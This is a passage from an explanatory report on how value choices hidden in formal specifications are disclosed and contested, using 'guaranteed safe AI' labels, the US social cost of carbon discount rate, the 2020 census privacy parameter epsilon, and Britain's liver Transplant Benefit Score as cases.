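|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Amount invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |

The differences in trust and investment could easily be due to chance. The proof did make people feel that they understood the adviser better, although the text about it contained mostly assurances of correct results and little explanation of how the adviser worked. That could weaken accountability, because people who think they understand a system may ask fewer questions about it. However, the money was imaginary, and people might be more careful with their own.

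*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, also found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants wanted verification seals the most, even though they understood them the least.

People say they value proofs. Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, asked 200 people what would make them more willing to use a password manager. Of these, 86.5 percent said it would help if the software were "mathematically correct", and one respondent liked that version "because mathematics doesn't lie". But 76.5 percent said certification by the "Password Manager Security Group" would help, and the researchers had made that group up, so people may agree with anything that sounds reassuring.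 In a smaller study, ten people used a password manager with a green icon beside the features presented as verified, and three concluded that the whole product was verified.

The adjective can matter too. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change how people judged particular situations, but it led them to see the AI as more benevolent, as if it were a person.

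None of these experiments tested the phrase "provably safe", or whether hearing about a proof makes people more likely to accept the specification behind it. Researchers could test for this effect by showing two groups the 110 MWh limit, telling only one group that the AI provably meets it, and asking both whether the limit is fair. There is reasonable evidence that people overestimate what a technical assurance covers, but little evidence that a proof makes them trust an AI system more.

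### The argument over "guarantee"

Researchers also disagree about the word "guaranteed" in guaranteed safe AI, the name that Dalrymple and colleagues gave their approach. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, quotes Andrew Dickson, who argues that any proof will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, whose engineers had guarantees that its software would run as designed but no proof that it would land safely. Dickson would object less if researchers claimed only to produce rough estimates of failure rates. The post also quotes Tom Dietterich, who says that safety "in an open world cannot be proved", because nobody can fully measure what they do not know.

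The post denies promising "100% safety" and accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but says a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. It adds that a guarantee can be a limit on probability instead of a promise of certainty. The post considers electrical grids a good use for the method and chatbots a poor one, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

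This is a good defense of the method but a weaker defense of the label, because someone who reads only "guaranteed safe" doesn't learn that the guarantee depends on a model. Murray and van Oorschot observe that civil engineers also rely on mathematics, yet nobody describes a bridge as "formally verified".

The post, like Dalrymple and colleagues, lists public inspection of the specification as an advantage of the approach. That advantage depends on people who see the label going on to read the specification, rather than assuming they don't need to.

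### What a label would have to disclose

A more honest label would say what the developer has proved and who chose it. For the grid AI, it might look like this:

| Item | Possible entry | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Proved to keep unserved energy below 110 MWh in each shortage | See that the proof is about energy |
| Author | The vendor proposed the limit and the energy regulator approved it | Know whom to question |
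| Assumptions | Demand and line failures stay within the ranges in the model | Compare the model with what happened |
| Harms left out | Loss of power to medical devices at home | Ask for a change before the next shortage |
| Date of review | March 2026, with the next review due in March 2027 | Notice when the proof is out of date |

The date matters because assumptions change. The original article, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, which translates the code for the processor, was correct. The project no longer needs that assumption on some processors because it can now check the compiler's output. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits how modern processors run instructions ahead of time. Proofs that ignored this behavior remained valid, but they no longer supported some of the claims people had based on them.

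The list of omitted harms would be the hardest part to write. The operator can only list the omissions it knows about, and it has a commercial reason to keep the list short. A patients' group could help if the regulator let outsiders add entries.

A longer label might still have little effect. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, some participants worried that technical measures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about an AI that tends to flatter and agree with its users. Among 2,610 people, the more specific warnings slightly reduced trust in the AI but did little to reduce its influence. A disclosure label may therefore be more useful to journalists, regulators and patients' groups, who have the time and motive to follow it up.

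Those readers also need someone who has to respond to their complaints. Benjamin Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for careless certification and publishing the complaints they receive. Between January 2003 and his study, TRUSTe handled 3,416 complaints and required no site to change its practices as a result.

Connecticut is trying a different arrangement, in which independent organizations assess whether AI systems meet safety and governance objectives defined by the state. The governor signed a law in June that sets up this pilot program, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026). Voters can hold state officials responsible for those objectives, which they could not do if each developer wrote its own. But whoever turns the objectives into technical requirements may end up choosing the numerical thresholds.

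## The discount rate in the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage that one more metric ton of carbon dioxide will do. The United States government published this contested number from 2010 to 2025, and federal agencies used it to judge whether rules that cut emissions were worth their cost. Suppose a rule would prevent a million tons of emissions and cost $100 million. Its benefits would exceed its cost at $190 a ton, but not at $51 or $1. Agencies have used all three figures since 2017.

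Much of the difference comes from the discount rate, which sets how much weight future harm gets. Few value choices inside a formula have such a long record of public argument, although the social cost of carbon is not a safety specification, because no verifier checks anything against it.

### What discounting does

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so much of the damage comes decades or centuries after the emission. Economists convert later damage into today's money with a discount rate, r. Damage of D dollars in t years has a present value of

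D/(1 + r)ᵗ.

| Discount rate | Present value of $100 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | $13.80 |
| 3% | $5.20 |
| 7% | $0.12 |

At a 7 percent discount rate, a government that followed the formula would not spend 13 cents now to prevent $100 of damage a century from now.

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) explains how modelers use discounting to calculate a price per ton of carbon dioxide. They project population, economic output and emissions, then estimate the warming and damage in each year. They add a small amount of carbon dioxide and run the model again to find the extra damage in each year. They then discount each year's extra damage, add up the results through 2300, and divide by the amount of carbon dioxide added.

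### The Ramsey formula

A formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey breaks the discount rate into parts:

r = δ + η × g,

where

- δ is the rate of pure time preference, meaning how much less a person's well-being counts for each year it lies in the future,
- η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.

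An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. When consumption grows by g in a year, the value of an extra dollar falls by about η × g, and adding δ gives the discount rate.

Growth is an empirical forecast, though nobody can yet check one for the year 2200. The choice of δ is ethical. With δ at 1.5 percent a year, the well-being of someone living 100 years from now counts 23 percent as much as that of someone alive today, only because they live later. Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible". Economists can estimate η from how people respond to wages and risk, but using it to compare one person's loss with another's is an ethical choice.

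The formula helps explain a famous disagreement between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government in 2006, set δ at 0.1 percent and η at 1. With growth of 1.3 percent, his discount rate was 1.4 percent. Nordhaus, who developed one of the main climate-economy models, set δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2. His model had its own growth forecast, but using Stern's growth rate for both economists isolates the effect of δ and η.

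| Parameters, with growth of 1.3% | Discount rate | Present value of $100 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's δ and η | 1.4% | $24.90 |
| Nordhaus's δ, Stern's η | 2.8% | $6.32 |
| Stern's δ, Nordhaus's η | 2.7% | $6.97 |
| Nordhaus's δ and η | 4.1% | $1.80 |

Either change alone cuts the present value by roughly three-quarters. The two men could agree on every fact about the climate and still recommend very different policies.

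Stern defended a small δ as an allowance for the chance that a catastrophe leaves no future generations to protect. Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match the returns people actually get on their investments. At 4.1 percent, $1.80 invested today would provide $100 for the victims in a century. The working group noted that there is no guarantee anyone will set this money aside. It also pointed out that, in a simple model of saving, Stern's parameters imply that people would save 93 percent of their income, though Stern replied that allowing for technical progress lowers this figure. Although market rates can be observed, using them requires somebody to decide that today's savers should determine how much later generations count.

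Economists disagree less about the final rate than about its parts. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on long-term discounting. Their recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10 percent, which would value $100 of damage a century from now at anywhere from $100 to less than one cent today. But the median was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. The most common answer for δ was zero, while the average was about 1.1 percent. A government that published only a rate of 2 percent would therefore hide much of the ethical disagreement. The survey covered only experts, so it can't show what rate the public would choose.

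### From zero to a common figure

Before 2008, an agency could leave climate damage out of its calculations. That year, in *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, a federal appeals court rejected a fuel-economy rule that had put no value on lower emissions. The court accepted that estimates of the value varied, but ruled that it was certainly not zero. The Congressional Research Service (2017) cites the case in a review of the many federal rules that later used such estimates.

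At first, agencies chose their own figures. The Department of Transportation used $2 a ton for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide, while EPA had preliminary worldwide figures of $40 and $68. In 2009, officials from several agencies agreed on interim values. They picked $19 as the central one because it lay between two others, $5 and $33.

The 2010 estimates replaced the departments' differing figures with a calculation. The working group ran three models at each of three discount rates and, for a ton emitted in 2010, got averages of $5 at 5 percent, $21 at 3 percent and $35 at 2.5 percent. It chose 3 percent as the central rate, partly because this roughly matched the after-tax return on government bonds. Resources for the Future's *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis* describes the process as a gain in transparency and consistency,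 which it clearly was compared with the earlier figures.

The figures in the next table are for a ton emitted in 2020 and are in each period's dollars, so inflation explains a little of the change.

| Date | Figure per ton | What changed it | Who decided | How outsiders could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $26 | A common method, worldwide damage and a 3% rate | Officials from agencies and the White House | Comments on rules that used it |
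| 2017 | About $7 at 3%, $1 at 7% | Only damage within the United States, and a 7% rate alongside 3% | The president, then agencies | Comments on rules, lawsuits |
| 2021 | $51 | Worldwide damage and the 3% central rate restored | The president and a revived working group | Comments after publication, lawsuits |
| 2023 | $190 | A 2% central rate and new models | EPA | Comments on a draft, expert review |
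| 2025 | None | Withdrawal of the estimates | The president and a White House office | Lawsuits over later rules |
| Late 2026 | None | Repeals of climate rules under the new policy | EPA | Comments on each proposed repeal, lawsuits |

### Two changes of government

The working group updated its models in 2013, and the Federal Register's *Technical Support Document* (2013) gave public notice of the revision. The group later asked the National Academies to review its method. In January 2017 the Academies recommended dividing the calculation into four modules, for society and the economy, the climate, damages, and discounting. They also recommended a discount rate that varies with economic growth, as in the Ramsey formula, and regular updates with public comment and outside review. According to the Institute for Policy Integrity, the Academies largely endorsed the group's approach.

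In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the group. Agencies then made two value choices that each cut the central figure by a factor of about seven. Counting only damage within the United States lowered it from about $50 to $7, and discounting at 7 percent instead of 3 lowered it again, to $1. In 2020 a federal court in California rejected the use of the domestic figure to justify repealing limits on methane from oil and gas wells.

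President Biden revived the group on his first day in office. A month later it restored the earlier worldwide estimate, adjusted for inflation to $51. Several states sued, and a judge in Louisiana blocked the figure in February 2022, but an appeals court suspended that order within weeks and dismissed the case in 2023. Another appeals court dismissed a similar case led by Missouri. Both appeals courts held that the estimate alone had not harmed the states enough to let them sue, so opponents would have to wait for a rule that relied on it. A court could then examine whether the agency had explained its reasoning, which is easier for judges than choosing between discount rates of 2 and 3 percent.

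EPA published new draft estimates in 2022 and asked for comments. E&E News' *EPA floats sharply increased social cost of carbon* reported the figures as $120, $190 and $340 at discount rates of 2.5, 2 and 1.5 percent. EPA kept all three figures in the final version. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper wrote that the agency had followed all of the Academies' short-term recommendations. Cropper had co-chaired the committee that made those recommendations, which made her well qualified to judge but also suggests that few people were in a position to do so.

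The separate White House guidance on discounting, Circular A-4, changed during its comment period. Xie reports in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the default rate rose from 1.7 percent in the April 2023 draft to 2 percent in the final version that November. This change reduces the present value of damage a century away by about a quarter.

### Taking the number away

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. His order, *Unleashing American Energy* (2025), criticizes the calculation for "politicization, and the absence of a foundation in legislation". This complaint has some merit, since officials had chosen the rate and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), members of Congress disagreed over whether the estimates were sound or even too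 low. But the order also replaced the estimates without a vote in Congress.

In May 2025 the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations told agencies that the government no longer had a uniform estimate of the social cost of carbon (Clark 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). Clark told them not to put a dollar value on the damage from emissions, even where court rulings required them to measure the emissions. If an appeals court had held that a law required such a value, they should consult the Department of Justice about declining to follow the ruling. He gave eight examples of uncertainties that he thought made the dollar figures misleading, including the choice of discount rate and whether human emissions were changing the climate.

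Clark worried that officials would rely too much on a highly uncertain figure because it stood beside more solid ones, a concern that resembles a common criticism of formalization. But leaving the damage out of a sum has the same effect as setting it to zero, and nobody then has to defend zero as an estimate. According to Friedman, Michael Greenstone, an economist at the University of Chicago, objected that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

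EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* explains that the agency left out the cost of emissions because it said the repeal would affect temperature by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. EPA put the benefit of repeal at up to $1 trillion over 25 years. Resources for the Future included climate damage and found that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles alone would cost at least $700 billion. The two figures also differ for other reasons, particularly because EPA counted only the first two and a half years of each vehicle's fuel savings.

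In September 2026, EPA repealed most of its 2024 standards for power plants. GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards* lists the agency's estimate of the savings as $160 billion at a 3 percent discount rate, so EPA still uses the rate for the costs of regulation. EPA (2026) has also proposed repealing the remaining power plant standards, which it describes as having "virtually no benefit". Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026), in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, accuse the agency of hiding $2.2 trillion behind the $160 billion. Their organization, the environmental group NRDC, has sued to stop the repeal.

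### Who could follow the argument

The record gives supporters of formalization considerable evidence. Anyone could look up the rate, and critics knew exactly what to attack. When EPA proposed to repeal the power plant standards, for example, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, submitted a comment criticizing the 2024 analysis for using a 2 percent discount rate. Each time the White House changed hands after 2010, the figure changed within months. By the tests drawn from Bovens's definition of accountability, people could see and challenge the value choice, and an elected president could change it.

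A lawyer writing in JD Supra's *OMB Proposes to Revise Circular A-4* called the circular almost certainly "the most important document that most people have never heard of". Voters chose presidents with very different climate policies, but few can have known they were also choosing between discount rates of 3 and 7 percent.

Even a committed reader could struggle to explain the jump from $51 to $190. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) complained that EPA used "transparent" and similar words 14 times but never showed how much each factor had contributed. An outsider can work out a rough answer, because both sets of estimates include a figure at 2.5 percent:

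- Lowering the rate from 3 to 2.5 percent in the old estimates raises the figure from $51 to $76.
- Switching to the new models at 2.5 percent raises it to $120.
- Lowering the rate to 2 percent raises it to $190.

The lower discount rate therefore multiplied the figure by about 2.4, and the other changes together multiplied it by about 1.6. This split is approximate because EPA's new rates also vary with economic growth. But the calculation takes only a few minutes with published numbers, and EPA could have included the result.

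Attention to the discount rate may also have drawn scrutiny away from other choices. In 2010 the working group gave its three models equal weight, although at a 3 percent discount rate they produced averages of about $28, $30 and $6 a ton. Leaving out the lowest would have raised the central figure from $21 to $29 without changing the rate.

The group also had to decide how to count damage in poor countries. It considered a loss of $500 per person in two countries, one with an income of $2,000 per person and the other with $40,000. The loss is a quarter of income in the first country and just over 1 percent in the second. With an η of 1, the loss in the poorer country would count 20 times as much, and with an η of 2, 400 times as much. The Ramsey formula uses η this way between generations, so damage to future people counts less if they are richer. The group declined to apply the same reasoning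 between countries and counted both losses as $500.

Its reason was that a full account would also have to weight the costs of cutting emissions by who paid them. But its report spends about seven pages on the discount rate and only a paragraph and a footnote on poor countries, whose residents could not vote for any of the presidents who changed the figure.

### How much of this applies to AI

Many AI systems already contain something like a discount rate. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, and its designers usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose the grid operator's AI plans in hourly steps with a γ of 0.99. A blackout a week away then counts only 18 percent as much as one now. Designers often choose a value of γ that makes training work well, and may never think of it as a decision about future harm.

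The public could argue over the carbon discount rate because federal rules are normally open to public comment and court challenge, and because independent economists had rival models and could recalculate the result. These conditions would not automatically hold for a private developer's γ. If the vendor of the grid AI kept γ in a confidential file, residents might not know it existed, and no law would necessarily require the vendor to justify it.

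The carbon figure was also unusually easy to debate, because a reader could multiply dollars per ton by a number of tons. A specification for an AI system may contain hundreds of interacting parameters, most of which have no such simple meaning. Publishing them all would be less useful than publishing the few that change the decision, along with the results if those were set differently.

A parameter's legal status also affects how easily it can be changed. One signature was enough to withdraw the carbon estimates, and an AI company can change a limit in its own framework just as quickly. California's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries is in a statute, so changing it would take another act of the legislature. A statute gives a published value choice more protection, but it would also make a bad one harder to correct.

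## The privacy parameter in the 2020 United States census

The 2020 census resembles a verified AI system more closely than the social cost of carbon does, because the Census Bureau protected the results with differential privacy. This method guarantees a limit on what the results reveal about any one person. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of this guarantee, and a committee at the Bureau had to choose its value.

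Federal law forbids the Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a person, and leaving out names is not enough to prevent identification. Suppose a block has three residents, and the tables give their lowest age as 20, their median as 30 and their average as 40. The ages must add up to 120, so the third resident is 70. *Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy, 2022) recounts that computer scientists proved in 2003 that enough statistics about a database let an attacker reconstruct all of it. The Bureau later tried such an attack on its own 2010 tables, with the help of public data, and succeeded for as much as 17 percent of the population, according to *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020).

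### What epsilon limits

Let M be a method that turns people's answers into published statistics. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's answers, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S].

When the privacy parameter ε is small, the Census Bureau would have been almost as likely to publish the same results if any one person had answered differently. Reading the results can therefore change someone's odds about that person's answer by a factor of at most e^ε.

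Suppose Ana lives on a block of ten people, and a neighbor knows whether each of the other nine is Hispanic. An exact count of Hispanic residents would reveal whether Ana is Hispanic. One standard method adds random noise to the count, with an average size of 1/ε people. The table assumes that the neighbor initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Ana is Hispanic.

| ε | Most the neighbor's confidence can rise to | Average error in the count |
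|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 10 people |
| 0.25 | 56% | 4 people |
| 1 | 73% | 1 person |
| 5 | 99% | 0.2 people |

More privacy therefore means a less accurate count. An error of four people makes the count for Ana's block nearly useless but hardly matters in a city of 100,000, so the loss of accuracy mostly harms small places and small minorities.

The epsilons of separate tables also add up, and the Bureau calls the total its privacy-loss budget. If the budget is 1 and the Bureau publishes ten tables about Ana's block, it can give each table an epsilon of only 0.1, and the average error rises to ten people.

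### From 0.25 to 19.61

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of Bureau executives, set the budget. In a memo, the Census Bureau (2019) reported a value of 0.25 for a 2018 rehearsal and warned that the data might be too inaccurate for any purpose except testing. On June 9, 2021, the Census Bureau (2021) announced a final value of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw voting districts.

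| Data | ε | Most that anyone's odds can change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 rehearsal | 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| Demonstration data, April 2021 | 12.2 | About 200,000 times |
| Redistricting data, June 2021 | 19.61 | About 330 million times |

With a factor of 330 million, someone who thought there was one chance in a million that Ana had given a particular answer could in principle become more than 99 percent sure of it. This is the worst case across all the redistricting tables combined, and a real attacker would probably learn far less. But the proof is just as valid at 19.61 as at 0.25, and people tend to expect more from such guarantees than they provide. The 19.61 figure combines 17.14 for data on people with 2.47 for data on housing. It covers only this release, and the committee set separate parameters for the next set of tables.

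The Bureau's consultation with people who use census data began badly. In July 2018 it asked them which statistics they used, without telling them it was planning a major change in how it produced the data, according to Bouk and boyd in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*. Users answered that they needed everything. The Bureau then published the software from its rehearsal, which was 62,572 lines of Python according to *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020). Most had no use for the code and asked for sample data instead.

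Starting in October 2019, the Bureau released five rounds of demonstration data, made by running the 2010 census answers through the new system. Many users found the errors in the November 2020 round unacceptable. In *New DAS Phase*, the Bureau said these errors arose because it had deliberately held the budget fixed, and that it would stop doing so. After the April 2021 round, users reported that data for tribal areas had become less accurate, and that errors differed between large and small places and between racially diverse and more uniform ones.

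The committee responded by changing the algorithm and raising the privacy-loss budget from 12.2 to 19.61. Most of the increase went to population totals and counts by race and ethnicity for groups of blocks and larger areas. The Bureau refused a request for nearly perfect accuracy in every block because that would have left no working privacy protection. The National Congress of American Indians wanted each state's figures for tribal areas published without noise, but the Bureau declined, according to *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024).

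### The choice behind the errors

The complaints about accuracy stemmed mainly from a later step that removed negative numbers, not from epsilon. Random noise can make a small count negative, but the Bureau had decided early on that its system must produce a list of whole people, partly because its other software needed data in that form.

Suppose 100 blocks are empty, and noise adds two people to half of them and subtracts two from the other half. The errors cancel out. If the Bureau then raises every negative count to zero, 100 people appear in empty blocks. Because the Bureau kept each state's total exact, it has to remove 100 people from other blocks in the state. Early versions of the system inflated the populations of small areas, and boyd and Sarathy trace most of the concerns about data quality to the removal of negative counts. They report that the Bureau chose such a large epsilon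 partly to limit the damage.

The format of the data was therefore also a value choice, and it influenced the disputed privacy parameter. The Bureau had expected that publishing fractional or negative counts of people would confuse users, lawyers and judges. Few outsiders could have guessed that avoiding this confusion would weaken the privacy guarantee.

### Alabama's lawsuit and the missing benchmark

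Alabama sued in 2021 to block the new method, objecting that the noise would spoil the data. The court ruled for the government on procedural grounds without addressing the technical questions, and the case ended that September. A paid expert witness in the case criticized the privacy protection as too weak, telling reporters that the inventors of differential privacy "regard such a high epsilon as pointless".

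A group of political scientists and statisticians compared the demonstration data with the published 2010 census and concluded that the new system would harm redistricting. Other researchers replied that the comparison proved little, because the Bureau had also altered the published 2010 data. The unaltered answers were confidential, so only the Bureau could measure how much error the new system added.

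According to boyd and Sarathy, one of whom had interviewed people involved in the dispute for four years, the two sides misunderstood each other because they viewed census figures differently. The Bureau's scientists regarded all the figures as estimates and expected users to welcome a precise statement of the uncertainty. Many users had treated the published figures as the true count and felt deceived when the Bureau began pointing out errors in data it had long asked them to trust. Each new explanation of the data's limits made matters worse by giving users another reason to doubt the data.

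Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022) defended their comparison in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, writing that their main goal was to evaluate a policy. This defense is reasonable because mapmakers use whatever figures the Bureau publishes, and a change in those figures can move a district boundary whichever version is closer to the truth.

### The secret method that few people protested

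For the three censuses before 2020, the Bureau had relied mainly on data swapping. If a household stood out, for example as the only Asian family on its block, the Bureau swapped its record with a nearby household's. It kept the details secret because they could have helped someone undo the swaps. The share of households it swapped in 2010 is still not public, though boyd and Sarathy infer from technical presentations that it was between 2 and 4 percent.

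Swapping involved the same trade-off as differential privacy. More swaps protected privacy better but made the data about minorities less accurate, and an official had to decide how many to make. Nobody outside the Bureau could measure the resulting bias. Many users did not know that the Bureau altered the data, so the lack of protest did not show that the public accepted the choice. Before the 2010 census, the officials in charge worried that the published data might be vulnerable, but they kept swapping, "relying heavily on swapping and public ignorance", in the words of boyd and Sarathy.

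### More accountable, or easier to attack?

One answer is that the open method was more accountable. Users could see the privacy parameter, test its effects on their own towns and get the committee to change it. Tribal areas got more accurate data because people complained, which could hardly have happened with a secret swapping rate.

On the other view, openness mostly gave the Bureau's opponents something to attack. Privacy experts could have checked the system with the noisy figures from before the Bureau removed the negative numbers, but the Bureau did not provide those figures in time. Most of these experts would not vouch for a system they could not test, and most privacy groups stayed silent too. Opponents then used the experts' uncertainty as an argument against the system. Some officials began to wonder whether transparency was being used against the Bureau.

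Abdu and colleagues also point out that although outsiders influenced the settings, they had no say in whether the Bureau used differential privacy, because it treated that decision as a matter of legal duty.

The consultation also favored accuracy over privacy. Cities, researchers and mapmakers had strong reasons to demand accuracy and the staff to analyze demonstration data. The roughly 330 million people whose privacy was at stake had no comparable representation. Publishing the parameter made the committee answer to the people who could interpret it, and most of them wanted less noise, so it isn't surprising that epsilon rose.

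### A registry for epsilon

Companies that use differential privacy can choose epsilon without this scrutiny. In 2019, Nitin Kohli, Deirdre Mulligan and Cynthia Dwork, one of the method's inventors, proposed a public Epsilon Registry. They had interviewed people implementing the method and found no agreement on how to choose epsilon. A registry would let organizations learn from one another's choices and let outsiders compare them.

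The idea has led researchers to compile lists of the privacy parameters that organizations disclose. Disclosure is voluntary, so a company that would rather not defend its parameter can withhold it.

An entry would also need to include more than epsilon, such as the period it covers. A company that uses an epsilon of 2 per user per day reaches a total of 730 in a year, but a list showing only epsilons would make it look far more protective than the census, which used 19.61.

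### The ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned the method. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), forbids adding random noise to any statistical product. The Bureau must instead publish less detail, for instance by rounding figures or combining small areas, and may withhold figures as a last resort. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Bureau interprets the ban as covering swapping too, so it cannot return to its earlier method.

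A department spokesperson argued that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the data, but gave no examples when asked, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The department issued the order without asking for public comment. Users received no demonstration data about abolishing epsilon, although they had received five rounds about its size.

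Bureau leaders defended the order at a statistics conference in August. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the leaders called the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality a policy question rather than a technical one. Several audience members accepted that putting accuracy first was a policy choice, but said banning a method was a technical decision for experts.

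The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* (2026), which takes no position on the order, makes a similar distinction. It says accountable policymakers should set the acceptable level of risk, and statisticians should choose the method that meets it with the least loss of useful data. Under that division, an elected government was entitled to overrule the committee on epsilon. It could have ordered a higher value, which would have made the data more accurate and left the choice visible.

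The Bureau would still face the trade-off if it stopped adding noise. To protect Ana, it might publish the number of Hispanic residents only for areas with at least 100 people, and someone would have to choose that threshold. Most readers would understand it more easily than an epsilon. But the Bureau plans to assess risks case by case, so many separate decisions about rounding and grouping may replace the single published epsilon, leaving critics no total to challenge.

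The loss of detail could be large. The Bureau last published redistricting data without noise in 1980, when the file had no count of voting-age people and covered individual blocks only in some areas. John Abowd, who led the move to differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, expects most mapmakers to find such data unusable. In August the Bureau also indefinitely delayed the latest annual results of the American Community Survey, its largest survey of households.

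The noise ban may affect which questions the 2030 census includes. The administration has proposed leaving noncitizens without green cards out of the count and dropping the questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked planning documents cite the ban as a reason for dropping those questions. The public had until October 13 to comment on the proposed changes, according to *Counted* (Hardy, 2026). If the questions are dropped, users will lose the data on minorities whose accuracy they disputed in 2021.

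A new administration could revoke the order before 2030, but the Bureau is already revising its plans to follow it. The Bureau intends to release new demonstration data in mid-2027, including a simulated version of the confidential file. Outsiders could then compare protected and unprotected data, which they could not do when the Bureau was choosing epsilon.

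## Organ allocation formulas in Britain and the United States

The census dispute doesn't show how much of the public's influence came from a published number and how much from the Bureau's willingness to consult. Organ allocation helps separate the two. Planners in Britain and the United States each proposed a formula for giving donated organs to the patients whose lives they would extend the most. Britain adopted its formula for livers in 2018, three years after a patient group objected to a central feature. The United States argued about kidneys for a decade and gave up most of the idea.

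### The Transplant Benefit Score

In 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in Britain, set up a working group to choose a new system for allocating livers. At the time, livers went to regional transplant centers, whose doctors chose patients mainly by need. The group wanted the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the developers simulated three alternatives using past patients. One ranked patients by need, another by survival after the transplant, and the third by the difference between survival with and without it. The third became the Transplant Benefit Score, which since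 March 2018 has determined who is first in line for most livers from brain-dead donors.

The score counts survival only up to five years. If S₁(t) is a patient's chance of being alive after t years with the liver on offer, and S₀(t) is the chance without a transplant, the score is in effect

∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt,

the average number of years gained within the five-year window. Two invented patients show what the window does.

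| Patient | Years lived out of the next five, without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 30 |
| Aged 60 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 12 |

The score ranks the 60-year-old first, but would rank the 25-year-old first if it used a lifetime horizon. By stopping at five years, it gives every later year a weight of zero. If later years counted k times as much as the first five, the younger patient would score 0.8 + 29.2k and the older one 2.6 + 9.4k. The younger patient would come first for any k above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

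There is a reasonable case for helping the 60-year-old, who will probably die sooner without this liver, while the 25-year-old has more time to wait for another. But the developers did not choose five years for that reason. They chose it because data for that period "were readily available", according to a passage quoted by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

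The window also weakens the comparison between survival with and without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues point out that because about 85 percent of patients survive five years after a transplant, almost every group gets about 4.5 years for the "with" half of the calculation. The score therefore mostly measures how soon someone would die without a new liver. Researchers who modeled the scores of patients assessed in Edinburgh found the same pattern. The median predicted survival with a transplant was 1,573 days for patients aged 25 to 49 and 1,599 days for those aged 60 or over. Without one, it was 861 days for the younger group and 263 for the older. As a result, the older group's median score was nearly twice as high, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures.

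### How long the problems took to surface

PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, pointed out the flaw before the scheme began. Doctors often diagnose this liver disease in a patient's twenties or thirties. Responding for the charity in *New liver offering scheme proposed*, Walmsley (2015) supported ranking by benefit in principle but warned that the five-year cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. The scheme started with the cap in place, and an update of the score's estimates in October 2022 kept it.

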